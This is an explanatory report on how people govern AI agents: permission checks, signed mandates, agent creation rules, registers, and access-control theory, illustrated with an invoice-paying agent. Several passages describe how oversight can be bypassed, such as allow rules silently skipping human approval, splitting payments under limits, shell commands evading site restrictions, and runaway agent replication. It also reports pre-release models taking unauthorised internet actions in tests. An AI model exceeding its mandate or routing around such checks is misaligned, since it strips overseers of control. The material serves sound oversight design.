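# Human Authority over AI Agents: Creation, Mandates, Permissions, Suspension and Retirement, and How It Is Enforced

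## Agents, authority and what it means to have a human in the loop

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent can book a flight, edit code or send money itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes copilots, which produce content on request, from autopilots, which take actions towards a goal on a user's behalf. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) makes a similar distinction, counting a coding tool as an agent if it plans and acts by itself, but not if it only auto-completes code. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

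Because agents act, somebody has to decide which agents exist, what each is for, what it may do and when it stops. People can make those decisions, delegate them to software, or fail to make them.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The company is the principal. Its head of finance has authorised the agent to pay up to 5,000 euros per payment and 40,000 euros per week, to approved suppliers only, for 90 days. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for digitally signed mandates, similarly combines conditions on each call with quotas on the running total.

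### From proposal to effect

When an agent uses a tool, its model outputs a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the three parts of the request as an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. To pay an invoice of 3,200 euros, the request might name a "make payment" tool and give the supplier's account number, the amount and a reference as input. No money moves until the surrounding program runs the request, and the program can refuse it. Once the model receives the outcome, it makes another request or gives a final answer, which ends the cycle.

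Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this surrounding program the harness and argue that one should always assess the whole arrangement:

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment in which actions have their effects, and $U$ the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness holds the credentials, the memory, the retry logic and any approval gates, where an action waits until a designated party allows it. Zhu and Cai say three judgements should be kept separate: the model's proposed action, the harness's policy decision, and the final authorisation by the service that carries out the action. In the invoice case, the model proposes to pay 3,200 euros, the harness checks the payment against the limits and the supplier list, and the bank checks whether the credential is valid for the account.

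The harness can settle many calls before a person sees them. Anthropic lists six checks that Claude Code, its coding agent, applies to each call in a fixed order. Hooks, which are scripts that can refuse a call outright, run first. Deny rules come second and block any call they match, even if a hook approved it. Ask rules then send matching calls to the developer's own code for confirmation. The fourth check is the permission mode, a setting for the whole session that in its loosest form approves nearly every call that reaches it. The fifth is the allow rules, which approve most calls they match. Any call still unsettled goes to a function named canUseTool, where the developer can ask a person to decide. The person therefore sees only the calls that no earlier check refused or approved, plus any that an ask rule singled out.

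Some tool calls bypass the developer's program. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application receives a record of it. An approval screen in the application would then come too late to stop the operation.

### Ability, permission and authority

An agent's ability, permission and authority are distinct but easily confused. Ability depends on both the model and the tools around it; Zhu and Cai point out that changing the available commands can alter results while the model stays the same. Permission is the access to a particular resource or operation that the surrounding system allows. Authority is the right to act that the principal has granted. The record of that grant is the mandate, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines as something the principal creates by an act of authorisation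 and can revoke. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, add that an automated system generates no authority of its own and exercises only what somebody with the right to act has passed to it.

An agent may be able to do something it is not permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can build a valid order for a stockbroker, but the system around it blocks the operation that places orders. Similarly, the invoice agent's model can write a valid request to pay a supplier who is not on the list, but the payment software rejects it. An agent may also have permission to use something that its model can't, such as an archive of handwritten delivery notes that the model cannot read.

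For ability and authority, *ARC* (2026), a governance design for robots, has the case of a system that can administer medication. Whether it may do so in a clinic depends on the setting, the patients and the supervision in place, and making the machine more skilful settles none of that. (*ARC* uses the word "permission" for this sort of authorisation. Usage in the field is not uniform.)

The gap between permission and authority is harder to notice, because nothing stops the agent and no error appears. Zhu and Cai cite an incident report in which Anthropic described pre-release models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards, and a third party's test environment was either misconfigured or connected to the internet on purpose. The network let the traffic through, although nobody had authorised the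 actions. Zhu and Cai note that the incidents show boundaries failed in those tests, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

Credentials are a more mundane source of the same gap. Bucci and Lu explain that a credential can show that a system may perform a class of actions but omit the conditions and purposes of the original grant. Suppose the IT department gives the invoice agent a token that a human clerk used to have, with a bank limit of 50,000 euros. The agent now has permission to pay ten times what the head of finance authorised. The opposite mismatch is only a nuisance. If the head of finance approves a new supplier on Monday and the payment software's list changes on Wednesday, then for two days the agent has authority it cannot use.

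Telling an agent about a limit does not change its permissions. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that the program enforces permission rules, not the model, so instructions affect what Claude tries to do but not what the program allows. A prompt that forbids payments above 5,000 euros may well affect the agent's behaviour, but the bank will still accept a payment of 6,000. Restricting a tool can also achieve less than it seems to. If Claude Code's web-fetching tool is limited to approved sites, an agent with command-line access can still reach any address through an ordinary download program.

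Authority is also a legal concept, much older than software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt calls the most authoritative text on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that another person will act on its behalf and under its control, and that person consents. Software fits this definition rather badly because the definition requires two consenting persons, and Kolt uses the doctrine as a source of principles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) separates actual authority, which a principal confers, from ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably rely on it. The distinction matters for anyone who lets an agent deal with outsiders. If a court applied it to the invoice agent, a company that had let the agent agree payment dates with suppliers for months might have to honour a date that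 the head of finance never authorised.

Even a careful grant leaves questions open. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform, and asks whether any platform will do, whether the agent must come back for consent, and whether it may hand work to other agents. The invoice agent's terms look much tighter, but they leave a gap too. Suppose an invoice for 12,000 euros arrives and the agent pays it in three instalments of 4,000. Each payment is under the limit, so the payment software permits all three, but the head of finance would probably deny having authorised this. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted as well as whether the rules allowed it. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from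 what the user asked for.

### Where a human can stand

"Human in the loop" can mean any of several positions. Zhu and Cai stress that each one comes with different information, a different delay and a different workload. For the invoice agent they look roughly like this:

| Position | What the person sees | What the person misses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The purpose, the limits and the supplier list | Every invoice that has yet to arrive |
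| Approving a plan | Tuesday's payment run: which suppliers, in what order | A wrong digit in an account number when the agent makes the payment |
| Approving one action | One payment, with its payee, amount and reference | The other two instalments of the same invoice |
| Monitoring | The stream of calls, or alerts drawn from it | One bad call among hundreds, or the moment to stop it |
| Reviewing afterwards | The week's payments and what came of them | Any chance to prevent them |

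People mix these positions in practice. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found four forms of oversight: setting controls beforehand through configuration, planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterwards. Earlier research, they say, had mostly portrayed oversight as happening during or after the work. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the mix could well differ elsewhere. Developers found agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, which meant looking at the tests rather than the code.

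*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is impossible for humans to approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers choose based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also favours relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. The choice of checkpoints is therefore consequential, since it determines which actions a person reviews.

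### Position and power

A person can hold any of these positions and still decide nothing. In the opinion article *Who May Command?*, Nguyen (2026) writes that "Human-in-the-loop describes a position." To command, Nguyen argues, a person must know what they are delegating, set its bounds, see material changes, and be able to intervene before an irreversible act and revoke the authority at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out similar requirements for reviewers, who need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse.

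A useful test of human control is whether a "no" would have changed anything. Zhu and Cai apply it to timing: if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control over it. Configuration can also remove that control by accident. For example, the invoice agent might run on Anthropic's developer kit, with its developer using canUseTool to show each payment to a clerk. Months later, a colleague might add the payment tool to the allow rules to reduce interruptions. Allow rules run before canUseTool, so payments would then go through without being shown to the clerk, who would still officially be their approver. Anthropic warns in its documentation that checks placed in canUseTool are "silently bypassed" this way, and one version of the kit prints a warning when it detects the simplest form of the mistake.

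Technical standards leave much of this to whoever builds the application. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) recommends ("SHOULD") that there always be a human in the loop who can deny tool calls, but requires ("MUST") that servers implement proper access controls. The protocol requires no particular way of involving the user, so a product can conform to it without asking anyone for approval.

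The organisation matters as much as the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the rules, processes and assigned responsibilities around overseers as part of oversight, alongside the overseers themselves. A clerk who can refuse payments has no real authority if a manager reverses every refusal. An administrator who can cancel the agent's bank credential can stop every payment, even if they never look at an invoice.

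### Decisions about actions and decisions about agents

The clerk decides about a payment. The administrator who cancels the credential decides about the agent, and that is a lifecycle decision. There are five of these:

- Creating an agent means bringing a new one into existence to act for some principal.
- Setting its mandate means recording what the principal authorises it to do, for whom, within what limits and until when.
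- Granting it permissions means giving it access to particular resources or operations that the surrounding system will then actually allow.
- Suspending it means stopping it from acting in a way that someone can later reverse.
- Retiring it means ending it for good, along with its credentials, its pending work and its duties.

Lifecycle decisions are few, and each covers a great deal. If the limits hold, a clerk who wrongly approves one payment loses the company at most 5,000 euros. The head of finance signs the mandate once, and it allows the agent to spend a little over half a million euros in 90 days.

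Software can record the difference. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' sign-in credentials, defines two flags for the actions that an agent signs. One indicates that the agent is acting within its mandate, the other that a human approved this specific action. A routine payment of 900 euros would carry only the mandate flag, while a payment that the company wanted checked would carry both flags and the approver's signature. A system can also reserve only some lifecycle decisions for people. In *Right to History* (2026), only humans can create agents, but an agent may pass part of its authority to another existing agent, up to the amount it has left.

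In everyday use, the two sorts of decision are easy to confuse. When Claude Code asks a developer for permission to run a command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, the prompt can offer "Yes" and, just below it, "Yes, and don't ask again". For commands of this kind, the second option saves a rule that normally applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A developer who picks it just to dismiss a prompt about one command has also granted a standing permission.

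## Creation: who may bring an agent into existence

Every new agent should have a unique identity, a mandate, credentials to act with, and a person who answers for it. For the invoice agent, these are its own account in the company's systems, the 90-day authorisation, the bank token and the head of finance. A developer can easily launch the software without providing any of them.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify a model-based program as an agent only if it runs in a loop, choosing each action based on the outcome of the last one.

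### Some awkward cases

Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent that looks up one supplier's record and stops after three seconds. The sub-agent still needs some formalities, because three seconds is long enough to make a payment if it has the access to do so. If it has its own instructions and its own access to the supplier database, somebody has created an agent, although its owner can be the owner of the agent that started it. If it uses its parent's credential instead, nobody can later tell which of the two made a given query. That seems like a reason to give the sub-agent its own identity, rather than to say that no agent was created.

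A copy of a running agent starts with everything the original had. If the original pays invoices under a weekly limit of 40,000 euros and each agent keeps its own running total, the two can together spend 80,000 euros a week, even though nobody has granted any new permission. Copying should therefore count as creation. The copy needs its own identity, and the two agents must either split the limit or share one running total.

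Scripts are a harder case. An agent that can write and run code might write a script that asks a model to sort some emails into folders, which involves no loop and so creates no agent. It might also write a script that passes the model's requests to tools and feeds the results back until the task is finished. Running that second script starts an agent, even though both scripts run as ordinary programs calling a web service. The new agent probably uses whatever credentials were available to the agent that wrote the script, and it has no mandate and no owner. If creation only counted once all four things existed, the rules on creation wouldn't cover this agent, and anyone could avoid them by leaving one of the four out. It works better to count an agent as created when a loop with access to tools starts, and to require the four things at that point.

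If a dormant agent's identity, mandate, credentials and owner are all still in order, switching it back on ends a suspension and does not count as creating an agent. But if the invoice agent has been off for six months, its mandate expired long ago and the head of finance may have changed jobs. Someone then has to make the same decisions as for a new agent, even if it keeps its old name.

### How many agents there are

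In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Software screens each action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system checks the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

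There are only forecasts for the number of agents worldwide. SC Media cites one from IDC, a market research firm, of a billion agents by the end of 2029. This figure is very rough because it depends heavily on what IDC counts as an agent.

A count of agents running at once is different from a count of creations, which also depends on how long each agent lasts. If the population is steady, with $N$ agents that each last a time $L$ on average, then $N/L$ new ones start per unit of time. If a person needs a time $t$ to approve each one, the number of people who must be approving at any given moment is

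$$A = \frac{N \, t}{L}$$

For 30,000 agents and a rather hasty 30 seconds per approval, this gives:

| Average life of an agent | New agents per hour | People approving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 179 | 1.5 |
| One day | 1,250 | 10 |
| One hour | 30,000 | 250 |
| Three seconds | 36 million | 300,000 |

The lifetimes are made up, but how much they vary between rows matters more than any single value. Having a human approve every new agent takes little effort if agents last a week, but is impractical if they last three seconds.

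### Three rules for creation

*Right to History* proposes the strictest rule, which allows only humans to create agents. Jing Zhang built this rule into PunkGo, a program that runs on a person's own computer and checks and records the actions agents submit to it. Every new agent must have a declared creator and purpose, and the creator may set an expiry date. An agent that tries to create another agent gets an error, and can only delegate to existing ones.

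In Zhang's benchmarks, PunkGo took about 1.3 milliseconds to record a "create" action of any sort and about 3 milliseconds to put an action on hold and then approve it, not counting the human's decision time. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from waiting for the person. An agent that needs a helper at 2 a.m. has to wait until somebody is awake to approve it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code and the world* describes a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

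Requiring a human to create each agent is less restrictive if existing agents can take on new work. A person could create 50 general-purpose agents in the morning, and other agents could assign them work all day. But when a human creates an agent, PunkGo fixes the outer limits of what it may change, and any authority the agent receives later must fit within them. An agent meant for unforeseen tasks therefore needs wide limits from the start, which somewhat defeats the purpose of requiring a human to create it.

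The rule also has a gap, because PunkGo records what agents report but doesn't start or confine programs. An agent that can run code could therefore start the looping script described above, and PunkGo would at most record that some program ran. To close the gap, whoever runs the computer would have to stop agents from launching unapproved programs and from reaching a model except through a channel that checks who is calling. Human-only creation also isn't among the five properties that Zhang tested.

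A looser rule lets agents create sub-agents from templates that humans have approved. The template fixes the sub-agent's model, tools, maximum access and maximum lifetime, and the creating agent fills in the task. For example, the head of finance might approve an "invoice reader" that can open one scanned document, has no bank credential, stops after 60 seconds and is limited to 20 copies at a time. Agents can then start invoice readers without taking any human time. A person is needed only to approve each template and to handle tasks that fit none of them, for which the agent waits as it would under human-only creation.

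The person approves a type of agent before seeing the tasks it will get. If the template has a free-text task field and broad tools, they are approving almost anything. Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents which are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely as a group. Checking templates one at a time would miss this. For example, an invoice reader that can see bank details and a messenger that can email suppliers may each look harmless, but the reader could pass the details to the messenger.

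The loosest rule lets agents create whatever they like within a budget, such as 100 sub-agents or 50 euros of computing. This takes no human time until the budget runs out, and it suits work that is hard to plan in advance, such as a research task that splits into an unknown number of questions. An agent and all its descendants have to share one budget. If every agent may start two others and each of those gets a new budget, the fifteenth generation alone can have 32,768 agents, more than Anthropic's entire platform had in August. Reid and colleagues list replicating agent populations among the failures that concern them. A shared budget limits how many agents are created but not what kind, and ten sub-agents with access to the bank are a bigger problem than a thousand that can only read.

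In practice the rules overlap. A person who approves 500 identical agents with one click has in effect approved a template, and a template with no limits on tools or tasks is little more than a budget. Combining the rules would be reasonable, with human approval for agents that last for weeks or hold powerful credentials, and templates for short-lived helpers.

### Whether a right can leak

The choice of rule also affects how well anyone can predict where a permission will end up. The classic result on this is decades older than AI agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning something that can act, such as a running program. Each column is an object, such as a file, and subjects count as objects too. A cell lists the rights that the subject has over the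 object. In one of their examples, a program called Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and lets a program called Joe execute Code and read Data. Leaving out the empty columns for Sam and Joe themselves, the matrix is then:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command in the example lets the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it. It checks for "own" in the giver's cell before it enters "read" in the recipient's.

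A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the matrix where it was not before. Sam owns Data and can let anyone read it, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects like him from the matrix before checking for leaks. Without Sam, nobody owns Data. Joe can create and share his own files, but no command lets him pass on his access to Data, so that access can't leak.

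That only took a few lines of reasoning, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do the same for every matrix and every set of commands. The proof uses a permission system to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation. The machine has a tape divided into cells that each hold a symbol, a head that sits at one cell, and a current state. Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z, the head is at the second cell and the state is q. The corresponding access matrix is:

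| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

The imitation works as follows:

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record its symbol. The right q shows the machine's state and the position of the head, and "end" marks the last cell so far.
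2. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, on reading X, the machine writes Y, moves left and switches to state p. The command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 has q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X, gives s2 the right Y and gives s1 the right p.
3. If the head moves right from s4, it has no cell to move to. The command for this case creates a new subject, s5, makes s4 its owner and moves the "end" marker to it. Unlimited creation therefore provides an unlimited tape.
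4. The machine's final state is a right like any other, and it leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will do so. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right leaks would be able to, so there is no such algorithm.

Without create commands, the question is decidable, because a matrix of fixed size has finitely many possible contents. With 10 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights, there are 600 yes-or-no entries and so $2^{600}$ possible matrices, or about $4 \times 10^{180}$. An algorithm can in principle work out which of them the commands can reach, but in practice this may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, and it probably takes exponential time. They also point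 out that limiting the number of objects, as every real computer does, doesn't make the question easy.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither overturns the main result. They also thought its definition of a leak was odd because it includes cases where a subject loses a right and then regains it. They prefer to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, which is also undecidable.

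Some systems can be analysed even when they allow free creation. Tripunitara and Li give an example in which a subject called alice owns one file and can create as many subjects and files as she likes. Nobody in this system can ever get the right to read anything, because the only command that grants that right requires the giver to have it already, and at the start nobody does.

The same goes for whole classes of systems. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that in the same year, 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size, even though it lets subjects create others. Ravi Sandhu later looked for the boundary between the two results. The reading list *The safety problem in access control* includes his 1988 analysis of "acyclic attenuating schemes". Roughly, each subject has a type, and rules set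 which types may create which. These rules can't form a cycle, except that a type may create more of itself if the new subject gets no more rights than its creator had. This looks a lot like creation from templates.

So the 1976 result is a weaker argument for human-only creation than it first appears. The decidable case also forbids new files, which most agents produce constantly, so a ban on agents creating agents doesn't satisfy its conditions. A simple rule limiting what new agents receive is more effective. If a new agent can hold only rights that its creator holds, no descendant of the invoice agent can gain a right that the invoice agent lacked, however many descendants there are. The problem comes from combining unrestricted creation with complicated rules for transferring rights.

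These results concern which rights an agent can get. Franco and Gershenson argue that what it will do with them is also undecidable, because present agents couple a model to a general-purpose computer. They say no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. The question becomes decidable when memory and running time are bounded, but it is again PSPACE-complete. Letting only humans create agents wouldn't help here, since the problem already exists with one agent.

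### Registration and owners

Whichever rule applies, people must be able to find out later which agents exist and who owns them. SC Media recommends that an organisation register each agent with a unique identifier and record its model, where it runs, its purpose and its accountable owner. The owner should be a named person rather than a department, so that someone can be reached at any hour and feels responsible for mistakes. The advice comes largely from Saviynt, which sells identity management software, so its claims about how badly other firms do this deserve some caution. Saviynt's Manish Acharya says enterprises typically skip naming an owner because everyone wants to move fast. His colleague Vibhuti Sinha often sees developers grant an agent broad access so that it works in testing, and then nobody narrows it.

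A person can't fill in a form for every short-lived sub-agent, so the software can write the entry and copy the owner from the parent agent or the template. Every agent then has a named human owner, though that person may not know about most of the agents listed under their name.

A register's effect depends on what happens to agents that aren't on it. If it is just a list, it contains only the agents that conscientious people added. A company can also have its identity system issue credentials only to registered agents. An unregistered agent then gets no credentials of its own, though it could still use its parent's, as the script in the earlier example did.

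SC Media describes "orphaned" agents that keep their access after the responsible employee has left, and their abandoned credentials are themselves a risk. Acharya proposes a succession policy under which another person takes over the departing owner's agents. PunkGo's formal model records who created an agent but doesn't provide for transferring it to someone else. That is understandable for one person's computer but inadequate for a company.

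A successor named in the register may know nothing about the agents. Suppose the head of finance leaves and her deputy suddenly inherits 40 agents. He can't judge whether each one is still needed, and the easiest thing is to leave them all running. A company could instead suspend inherited agents until the new owner has reviewed and accepted each one. Suspending the invoice agent might delay payments to suppliers by a few days. For an agent that monitors a hospital's equipment, a sudden stop could be worse than a few days with an inattentive owner, so before the first owner leaves, the company would need to name a successor who knows the agent.

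## Mandates and permissions: what an agent is for and what it may do

The invoice agent's mandate should state what the agent is for and what it may do, because whoever takes over the agent needs to know both. An email from the head of finance could serve as the mandate, but payment software can't check a payment against an email.

### The mandate as a formal record

*Mandato* proposes a form that software can check. Its model is the civil-law contract of mandate, under which one person acts in the name of another, so lawyers and auditors should find the record familiar. The system is still under construction, and the paper reports no test results. It defines a mandate as eight fields:

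$$M = (id, P, A, \Sigma, \Gamma, V, D, \sigma_P)$$

The head of finance could fill them in like this:

| Field | Contents | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| $id$ | A unique identifier | INV-7 |
| $P$ | The principal, tied to a verifiable identity | The company, identified by its electronic seal |
| $A$ | The agent's key, deployed software and model version | The invoice agent as installed on 1 October |
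| $\Sigma$ | The scope, which is a set of grants | Reading invoices and making payments |
| $\Gamma$ | Conditions on the circumstances of a call | Weekdays from 8 to 18, from the payment server only, for the purpose "supplier invoices" |
| $V$ | The period of validity | 1 October to 29 December 2026 (90 days) |
| $D$ | Whether the agent may issue sub-mandates, and how deep | Yes, one level |
| $\sigma_P$ | The principal's digital signature over all the other fields | The company's seal, applied by the head of finance |

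Each grant in the scope has four parts of its own:

$$g = (\tau, \Pi, \kappa, q)$$

Here $\tau$ is the tool, $\Pi$ the constraints on its inputs, $\kappa$ the oversight class and $q$ an optional quota. The oversight class is "auto" if the call can run directly, "confirm" if a person must confirm it first, and "forbid" if the software should refuse it. The invoice agent needs two grants:

| Tool | Constraints | Class | Quota |
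|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | The folder is "incoming" | auto | none |
| Make payment | The payee's account is one of 60 listed accounts, the amount is at most 5,000 euros, and a reference is present | auto | 40,000 euros per week |

A grant is admissible for a call if the signature is valid, the call fits the validity period and the conditions, the tool matches, every constraint holds, and the quota isn't used up. The software then decides as follows:

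$$\delta(c) = \begin{cases} \text{permit} & \text{if some admissible grant is "auto"} \\ \text{escalate} & \text{if some admissible grant is "confirm"} \\ \text{deny} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So it permits a payment of 3,200 euros to a listed supplier, but denies a payment of 6,000 euros or any payment to an unlisted account. No AI model takes part in the decision. The constraints can only be simple tests, such as whether a number is in a range or a value is on a list, so one line can explain each result.

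Even a form this simple is easy to get wrong. Suppose the head of finance later wants to confirm payments above 3,000 euros herself, and signs a new version with a third grant that puts them in the "confirm" class. A payment of 4,000 euros now matches both payment grants. As written, the rule gives "auto" grants priority, so the payment goes through without her confirmation. A "forbid" grant would fail for the same reason. She also has to lower the old grant's maximum to 3,000 euros. Quotas apply to each grant separately, so if both payment grants allow 40,000 euros a week, the agent can now pay out 80,000. She must split the quota too, perhaps into 25,000 and 15,000.

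### Whose act it is

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines a mandate by its role rather than its format. The mandate must be the principal's own revocable act, and the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf must originate from it.

The paper applies this definition to a thermostat. Somebody who sets it to 20 degrees gives the device a task and can change or clear the setting at will, so the setting counts as a minimal, partial mandate. The paper calls the thermostat a delegated system rather than an agent, because it has a mandate but doesn't weigh up situations. A setting that only tunes a service doesn't count as a mandate, because the behaviour it shapes originates in the designer's objectives. A preference for how quickly the heating warms up would probably not count either.

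Under *Mandato*'s rules, the thermostat's setting would authorise nothing, because it has no signature or end date and the software denies any action without a valid mandate. A mandate can also meet *Mandato*'s definition when it might not meet the role-based one. Suppose a vendor ships the invoice agent with a ready-made mandate, and the head of finance signs it without reading it. The software accepts the mandate because the signature is valid, but it's doubtful that the agent's behaviour originates in her decision rather than the vendor's. *Mandato*'s definition is better for building software, while the role-based definition is better for finding out whether anyone at the company actually decided what the agent would do.

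*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also separates instructions from mandates. If the head of finance tells the agent to pay an 8,000-euro invoice today, the payment is still outside the mandate. To allow it, she has to amend the mandate by the same kind of act that created it. A demand for urgent payment printed on an invoice isn't an instruction, since its source has no authority over the agent. The agent should treat it as evidence, possibly of fraud.

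### From "pay legitimate invoices" to accounts and amounts

What the head of finance really wants is for the agent to pay legitimate invoices. No payment system has a setting for that, so somebody must translate it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* writes the step as

$$J_t \longrightarrow (I_t, \phi_t, \rho_t)$$

where the mandate $J_t$ turns into intentions, a policy on what is allowed, and a profile of what matters and how much. In the paper's example, "take care of my travel" becomes standing intentions to monitor and book trips, a spending cap with a ban on unconfirmed bookings, and extra weight on punctuality. The invoice agent's intention might be to check the incoming folder every morning, and its profile might put more weight on avoiding late fees than on catching discounts. Its permissions come from the policy, which has to name accounts, operations and amounts. Some of the meaning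 gets lost there:

| What "legitimate" means to her | What the software checks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company deals with this supplier | The account is on the list | The agent can't pay a new supplier's genuine invoice |
| The goods arrived | A reference is present | The agent pays for goods that never came |
| The price is right | The amount is at most 5,000 euros | The agent pays an overcharge of 300 euros |
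| Nobody has paid it yet | The weekly total is at most 40,000 euros | The agent pays the same invoice twice |

The company could close some of these gaps by having the software compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. The check would then depend on whoever fills in the delivery notes. *Mandato* accepts that some misuse will satisfy every constraint, because "constraints bound *authority*, not *judgment*".

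*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines agency loss as the value of the best behaviour the mandate allows minus the value of what the agent did, with both values judged by the mandate. If a supplier offers 2% off a 2,000 euro invoice for payment within ten days and the agent pays on day 30, the loss is 40 euros. Losses from overly strict rules count too. If the agent wrongly believes its limit is 500 euros, it stays within its authority, but the invoices above that amount that it leaves unpaid still count as a loss. Agency loss excludes anything the agent does beyond its authority, which the paper scores separately as a violation.

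Whoever does the translation also gains power. An agent given only the sentence "pay legitimate invoices" might decide that an invoice is legitimate if the company has paid the supplier before. Another agent might accept any invoice that looks in order. Both could cite the same sentence as their authority, but the first can pay only 60 suppliers while the second can pay anyone. An agent that interprets its own mandate therefore partly sets it. Its interpretation can also drift, for example if it becomes less strict after a few complaints about late payments. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* therefore does not allow ordinary learning to change an agent's authority or hard limits, and requires explicit approval for such changes.

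A sensible division is for software to draft the rules and a person to sign them. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) describes an organisation of agents, one of which turns a person's requests into proposed tasks and points out ambiguities, but can't approve its own interpretation. The drafter still has some influence, because a busy person may sign 40 constraints after reading five.

### Access to things and power over the organisation

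The invoice agent's permissions give it access to a folder and a bank account. Zhu separates this kind of access from the power to change the organisation itself. An agent's "Permission" covers what it can read, which tools and channels it can use and where it can write. Its "Privilege" is the set of organisational changes its decisions can cause, such as approving work, spawning agents, and granting or revoking access.

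An agent that can only edit the list of approved suppliers cannot make payments, but it controls who can receive them. Judged only by its access, it seems safer than the invoice agent, but one bad entry could redirect payments for months. All five lifecycle decisions, from creating an agent to retiring it, are privileges in this sense.

Access is fairly easy to deny, by withholding a file or a credential. Privilege is harder to contain, because whoever approves something has to be able to see it. Zhu limits it through narrow scope, expiry dates, countersignatures, records and reversibility, and divides the powers among three roles:

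| Role | Access | Power to change things |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Only what its task needs | Low; it can start helpers within set limits |
| Reviewer | None until a case opens, then only that case | High; it can approve, reject, grant, revoke and roll back |
| Supervisor | Broad, through samples | Low; it can flag problems and halt a task |

In the invoice example, an operator makes the payments, a supervisor notices that one supplier's prices have doubled, and a reviewer decides whether to take that supplier off the list. The operator can't approve its own work, the supervisor can't change anything it inspects, and the reviewer can't open a case on its own initiative. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but makes no broad claims about how well it performs.

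AI agents can fill all three roles. A major change needs a second approval, but this can come from a human, another reviewer or an automatic check. The design stops any single agent from holding every power, but an organisation could follow it and still leave most grants to agents. Separate roles also help less if the same misleading document would fool all three agents. For consequential work, Zhu suggests using different models or fixed checks where shared blind spots matter.

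### Permissions to grant permissions

An agent can grant a permission it holds, as when the invoice agent lets a sub-agent make payments. It can also grant one it doesn't hold, as an IT administrator does when giving a clerk bank access that the administrator lacks. A limit based on what the granter holds restricts the invoice agent but not the administrator. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, distinguishes these two kinds of grant. If a sub-agent needs more authority than its parent has, the system must get a new grant from an independent authority rather than treat the extra authority as passed on by the parent.

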